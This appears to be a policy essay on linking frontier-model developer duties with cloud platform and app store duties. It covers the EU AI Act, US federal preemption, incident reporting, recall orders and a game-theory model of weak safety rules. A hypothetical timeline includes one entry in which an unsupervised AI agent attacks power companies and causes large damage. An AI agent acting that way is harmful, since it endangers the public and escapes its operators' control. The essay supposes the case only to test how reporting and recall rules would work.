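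Resilience also works at very different speeds. A company can install new software in days or months, while a new vaccine takes much longer to reach everyone, and better ventilation means rebuilding thousands of public buildings. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible, but point out that against nuclear weapons there is no adequate defence, so governments have to restrict the weapons themselves. An engineered pathogen probably falls somewhere in between. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, since the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

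The argument that safety depends on context best fits the deepfake advertisement, the robocall and the companion app. Small models can do all three, so a law about training runs would miss them however low its threshold. The argument also fits fake nude images of adults fairly well, because whether they are harmful depends on consent. Fake nude images of children are an exception, since no context makes them acceptable.

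The case for developer rules is strongest for the paid service that helps with a pathogen, the theft of weights and harm from an internal model. The developer of the paid service can refuse the request before anyone is hurt, and the other two cases involve no distributor. Safety may still depend on context inside a laboratory, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the developer controls that context. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt thresholds based on the model alone, but a much weaker reason to leave the company unregulated.

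Both sides are partly right about the modified open-weight model. Before the weights are published, only a duty on the developer can make it withhold them. After publication, no rule can recall the copies, and people's safety depends on the defences that Kapoor and colleagues want to build.

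## Combining developer and distribution rules for frontier models

A developer knows far more than anyone else about what its frontier model can do, while a cloud platform or app store can see where the model goes and can often cut it off. Lawmakers can connect duties on the two in four main ways:

1. A distributor may list only products that carry proof of the developer's compliance.
2. Developers must pass safety information down the supply chain.
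3. Distributors must report incidents up the chain.
4. A regulator's recall order binds the developer and its distributors together.

The EU AI Act contains a version of both developer and distribution rules, but mainly for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and systems built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that makes a system or model its "provider".

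Most of these connections are not yet in operation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to start. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August as planned, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), though some countries still had to set up those authorities.

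| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including distributors' checks | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Proof before listing

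artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* gives the distributor's procedure for a high-risk system:

1. Before supplying the system, the distributor checks that it has the CE marking, by which a maker declares that a product meets EU rules. It also checks for the written declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.
2. It checks that the provider and any importer have met certain duties of their own, such as putting their names and addresses on the system.
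3. If it has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must not supply it until someone has fixed the problem.
4. If it has already supplied the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider or importer does.

Importers, which bring in systems made outside the EU, must also check that the maker carried out the required assessment.

In Kraakman's terms, the distributor is a bouncer. Its check takes little effort but is only as reliable as the documents it checks. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems, so the marking shows only that the provider has made a claim, which a regulator can punish if it is false. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, a national authority that finds a marking or document missing must first tell the provider to fix the problem. If the provider doesn't, the authority can restrict the system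 or take it off the market.

The procedure does not work for frontier models because a general-purpose model has no CE marking. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that the Act's distributors handle AI systems, whereas the large platforms mostly offer models. Google's Model Garden offers more than 130 models and Microsoft's catalogue more than 1,700. A platform also does not become a model's provider by offering it, because the European Commission explains that placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time, which the developer has usually done already. Amazon or Microsoft could thus sell access to a frontier model whose developer had ignored the Act, apparently without breaching any duty to check.

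Lawmakers could close this gap without a new marking, because the Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They could forbid commercial platforms from offering a model above the compute threshold unless it appears on that list, much as Chinese app stores check whether an AI service has registered. Few models exceed the threshold, so even a host with hundreds of thousands of models would have little to check. But it would have to rely on uploaders to report a model's training compute honestly.

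An entry on the list would prove only that the developer had notified the Commission. For an entry to mean more, the Commission would need the power to remove it, as the FCC can remove a phone company from its robocall database. Platforms would then have to drop the model.

### Passing safety information down

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July, transfers the provider's duties to any distributor, customer or other party that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider loses its duties for that system but must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It need not help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

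Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The company has not altered the chatbot, but the new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Its legal position is less clear if personnel staff simply use the chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Regulators decide whether someone has substantially modified a high-risk system by comparing it with the version its maker assessed, but nobody has assessed a general-purpose chatbot in this way.

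Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier about the information and help the supplier will provide. The July amendment added AI models to the listed supplies, so a frontier developer whose model goes into a recruiting tool is now clearly covered. But the tool's maker may have bought access through a cloud platform and never dealt with the developer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) therefore recommends that each company make agreements only with its direct suppliers, which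 would collect what they need from their own suppliers.

Suppose 50 companies build recruiting tools on one chatbot, which relies on four models and three data sources. If each tool maker needed an agreement with the chatbot company and all seven of its suppliers, there would be 400 agreements. In a chain where companies contract only with their direct suppliers, there would be 57, with 50 between the tool makers and the chatbot company and seven between that company and its suppliers. But a warning can get lost or delayed at each step, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act does little to define what suppliers further up the chain owe one another.

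Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. The project had support or input from Apple and Microsoft, which would gain from narrower duties. The limit still makes sense for some suppliers, such as the operator of a search engine that an AI agent uses, who cannot know what the agent is for. The case for it is much weaker for a frontier developer, whose model largely determines how the product behaves.

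Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, wanted developers to hand over the model itself for high-risk uses, so that the company making the decisions could test everything. With a frontier model, that would create more places from which the weights could be stolen. Engler conceded that the proposal would probably make misuse slightly worse. Schnurr describes a safer arrangement that shares information according to its sensitivity. The developer publishes general facts, gives test results to customers in confidence, and shows security weaknesses only to a regulator or a trusted third party.

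### Reporting incidents up

If a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a distributor that has supplied it must immediately tell the provider or importer and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The national authority has seven days after the report to take appropriate measures.

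Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that only providers of high-risk systems must file the reports this guidance covers. Developers of models with systemic risk report under a separate article of the EU AI Act. Neither article requires a cloud platform to tell a frontier developer what the platform's customers have done with the developer's model. Meyers and colleagues identify another gap in the rules for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level. The developers of those models and the companies that build on those models need not exchange any information about serious incidents.

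A reporting duty for frontier models could work in three steps. A platform that found serious misuse would tell the developer within a day, leaving out customers' conversations unless the developer needed them to understand what had happened. The developer would decide whether the event met the legal definition of an incident and, if so, report it to the regulator. The regulator would then warn other platforms carrying the model. This procedure could have handled the Amazon finding that led to the export controls on Claude Fable 5.

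### Recall orders

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first talk to the provider and make any commitments it offers binding. Although the Act calls these measures requests, a provider that ignores one can face the same fines as for other breaches. The power covers only providers, so the Commission could not use it against Amazon, Microsoft or Hugging Face as distributors.

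An order that bound both would have to work roughly like this:

1. The regulator names the model and version, gives its reasons and sets a date on which the order lapses unless a court extends it.
2. The developer stops its own service and gives the regulator a list of every platform that carries the model.
3. Each platform disables the model within a fixed time and confirms that it has done so.
4. Companies whose products depend on the model receive notice and, unless the danger is immediate, time to switch.

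For a closed model that runs only on its developer's servers, steps 1 and 2 are enough, as the letter to Anthropic showed. Binding the platforms matters when they run their own copies or the developer refuses to cooperate. The TikTok law likewise bound American app stores and hosting companies. The order would do much less about an open-weight model, since it could not reach existing copies.

### How a weak rule on one company can lower safety

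Four sets of connections are more complicated than a single duty on the company nearest the customer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show why the single duty can make a product less safe. Their model has a regulator, a developer that creates a general-purpose technology, and a "domain specialist" that adapts it for one market. They move in this order:

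1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in and pays for it.
4. The specialist decides how much to add and pays for that.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share. If either company has pulled out, both get nothing.

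In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds *a*, the specialist adds *b* and the developer's share of revenue is *δ*, then:

developer's profit = *δ*(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

specialist's profit = (1 − *δ*)(*a* + *b*) − *b*²

Suppose the two companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

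Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone. The developer can leave safety entirely to the specialist, because the specialist would rather supply the whole 0.49 than abandon the product. The developer's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist also receives 0.245 in revenue but pays 0.49², or 0.2401, for safety, leaving a profit of 0.0049. The product is less safe than it was without the rule.

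The table applies the same formulas to other floors, with revenue still split equally.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
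| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal split, a floor on the specialist below 0.375 has no effect, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor. A floor of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49. The developer then takes about 88 percent of the revenue and adds 0.245, and the specialist makes no profit. Final safety is still 0.49. They prove that with costs of this form, whenever the companies share revenue, some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety.

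The pair of floors doubles safety and gives both companies more profit than they would earn without regulation. The companies would not reach that result on their own, because once the developer had paid for its share of safety, the specialist would earn more by cutting its own. A strict floor on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but the developer then takes all the profit, and few companies would enter such a market. The model is therefore an argument against weak downstream rules and against making the downstream company pay for strict ones alone.

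In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer compares the weak rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on suppliers, who then relax their own checks. Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which may be untrue of a companion chatbot that earns more by keeping lonely users talking. A frontier developer serves thousands of specialists, so a weak rule in one small market would hardly change how it trains its AI model. The warning about weak rules matters most for a country that regulates nearly every use of AI lightly and the developers not at all.

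### Federal and state rules in the United States

American lawmakers are moving toward duties on both developers and uses, with a different level of government responsible for each. The dispute is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. The draft was to leave alone state laws on:

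- child safety;
- computing and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms of permits;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The order allowed for further exceptions. It could not cancel any state law by itself, since that takes Congress or a court.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower form of preemption in June 2026, a month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), their discussion draft placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and left most companies that only use AI outside its scope. For three years, it would have displaced state laws on model development. These clearly include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but probably not state laws on app stores or AI therapy.

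The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* found that roughly three-quarters of the state AI bills it examined concern how AI is used. If the same proportion held for the more than 1,200 AI bills states introduced in 2025, about 900 would be largely safe from preemption of this kind. But counting bills gives a minor disclosure rule the same weight as SB 53, and the few state laws written for frontier developers are all in the remaining quarter.

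The survey cautions that a law can regulate development even if it is presented as regulating something else. If a state makes developers share liability for every fraud users commit with their models, developers have to change the models. Minnesota's ban on undressing tools has a similar effect, because a company must alter its image model or block the state's residents. Child safety laws are even harder to classify, since a state law requiring developers to test models in conversations with simulated children would fall within the December order's exception and also govern development. Congress would have to specify whether the exception applies to such laws, or courts would spend years deciding.

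Splitting oversight between federal and state regulators does not ensure that they share information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal department would receive developers' incident reports, while states would supervise the app stores and chatbots through which the same models reach children. A state regulator would learn of a fault only if the department shared the report. Congress could require the department to share reports, and could give each registered model a number that state distribution laws could refer to. Private contracts may also link developers' duties to distribution, as PYMNTS cites a law firm that expects those duties to spread into developers' contracts with suppliers and customers.

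### One model from training to withdrawal

Suppose a California company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The dates below assume that the laws in force or scheduled to take effect as of December 2026 do not change and that Congress passes no new ones.

| Date | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | Training starts | California's law already covers the company; it has filed a disclosure statement in New York and must notify the European Commission within two weeks |
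| October 2027 | The company's engineers start using Heron | California receives quarterly summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use |
| 10 January 2028 | Heron goes on sale on the company's website and two cloud platforms | The company publishes a transparency report; the platforms have no duty to check it |
| February 2028 | A German firm builds a tool on Heron that ranks job applicants | The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs written agreements with its suppliers |
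| 17 April 2028, 9 a.m. | One platform finds that a customer's unsupervised agent, running on Heron, has attacked power companies in New York and France and caused $1.2 billion in damage | The platform has no express duty to tell Heron's developer |
| 20 April 2028, 9 a.m. | The platform tells the developer | The reporting clocks start |

The EU's code of practice gives the developer two days to report an attack that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, so its first report is due on Saturday 22 April. New York's 72-hour deadline is 9 a.m. on Sunday 23 April, and California's 15-day deadline is 5 May. If the power cuts put lives in immediate danger, California's deadline is 24 hours. Otherwise, New York could learn of the attack 12 days before California, although the company would be unwise to tell only one state.

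The platform's three-day delay in alerting the developer matters as much as these differences. If the law had required an alert within 24 hours, the New York deadline would have fallen on Friday 21 April, and the developer could have started looking two days earlier for other agents like this one.

Suppose the Commission asks for Heron's withdrawal on 24 April. The developer shuts down its website, but if the platforms run their own copies, it has to rely on its contracts to make them stop. No American statute gives a regulator a general power to recall a model, so Washington would need another export-control letter or the developer's cooperation. A joint order would require both platforms to disable Heron by the same deadline.

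The German firm has done nothing wrong, but its recruiting tool stops working. It can switch to another model, though Schnurr's analysis suggests that a change that greatly affects accuracy may count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. The firm can avoid most of the delay if it has already tested a second model from another developer and included it in the original assessment. A regulator can more easily order a recall when it knows that customers have prepared for one.

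### Gatekeepers that build models

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models and sell other companies' models too. Meyers and colleagues warn that such platforms could favour their own products or sell them in bundles. Safety duties could make this worse. A platform could reject a rival's model on the pretext of caution, or cite its legal duties to demand a rival's list of known weaknesses.

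Both problems shrink if the platform has little to decide. It should receive a yes or no from the regulator's list, and sensitive documents should go to the regulator. The same check must apply to the platform's own models, and a developer that a platform turns away should get written reasons and a quick appeal. Platforms should still be able to tell officials about a rival's faults, and these limits would allow that. But officials would make the decision on published criteria, which was one of the main things missing when Amazon's findings led to the letter about Fable.

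### Blame, cost and direct sales

When several companies have duties, each can claim that another should have acted. Meyers and colleagues would keep one company primarily responsible before release to avoid duplicate work, then require all the companies to share information afterwards. Giving each company a separate task and deadline also helps. If Heron's developer files a false report and a platform fails to pass on a warning, a regulator can penalise each without working out how much of the damage each caused.

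The AI Act's opt-out is more troubling because a developer can avoid having to help the makers of high-risk systems by forbidding such uses in its terms, and then sell to them anyway. Schnurr proposes a similar opt-out for suppliers, but it would not apply if the supplier marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted them. Without that condition, the developer in Laufer's model could legally contribute nothing.

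Small companies face most of the paperwork. Meyers and colleagues warn that these companies may struggle to get agreements from every supplier, which would keep them out of high-risk markets. In the recruiting-tool example, if each agreement cost $5,000 in legal fees, a small firm would pay $40,000 if it needed all eight and $5,000 if it needed only one. The Commission's AI Office may publish free contract templates, and a developer could prepare one standard set of safety documents for all its customers. Small suppliers of open-source components are exempt from the agreements, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

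Some products, such as chatbots that open in a web browser, reach users without a distributor. A duty to show proof before listing must therefore apply to whoever offers the model to the public, including its developer. A model that only its developer uses is never offered to the public, so only duties on the developer can cover it.

Combining developer and distribution rules helps most when a foreign developer keeps its weights private and sells access through platforms that the regulator has authority over. Such a developer may be able to ignore a fine, but it would lose most of its European customers if every large cloud platform and app store in Europe dropped it.
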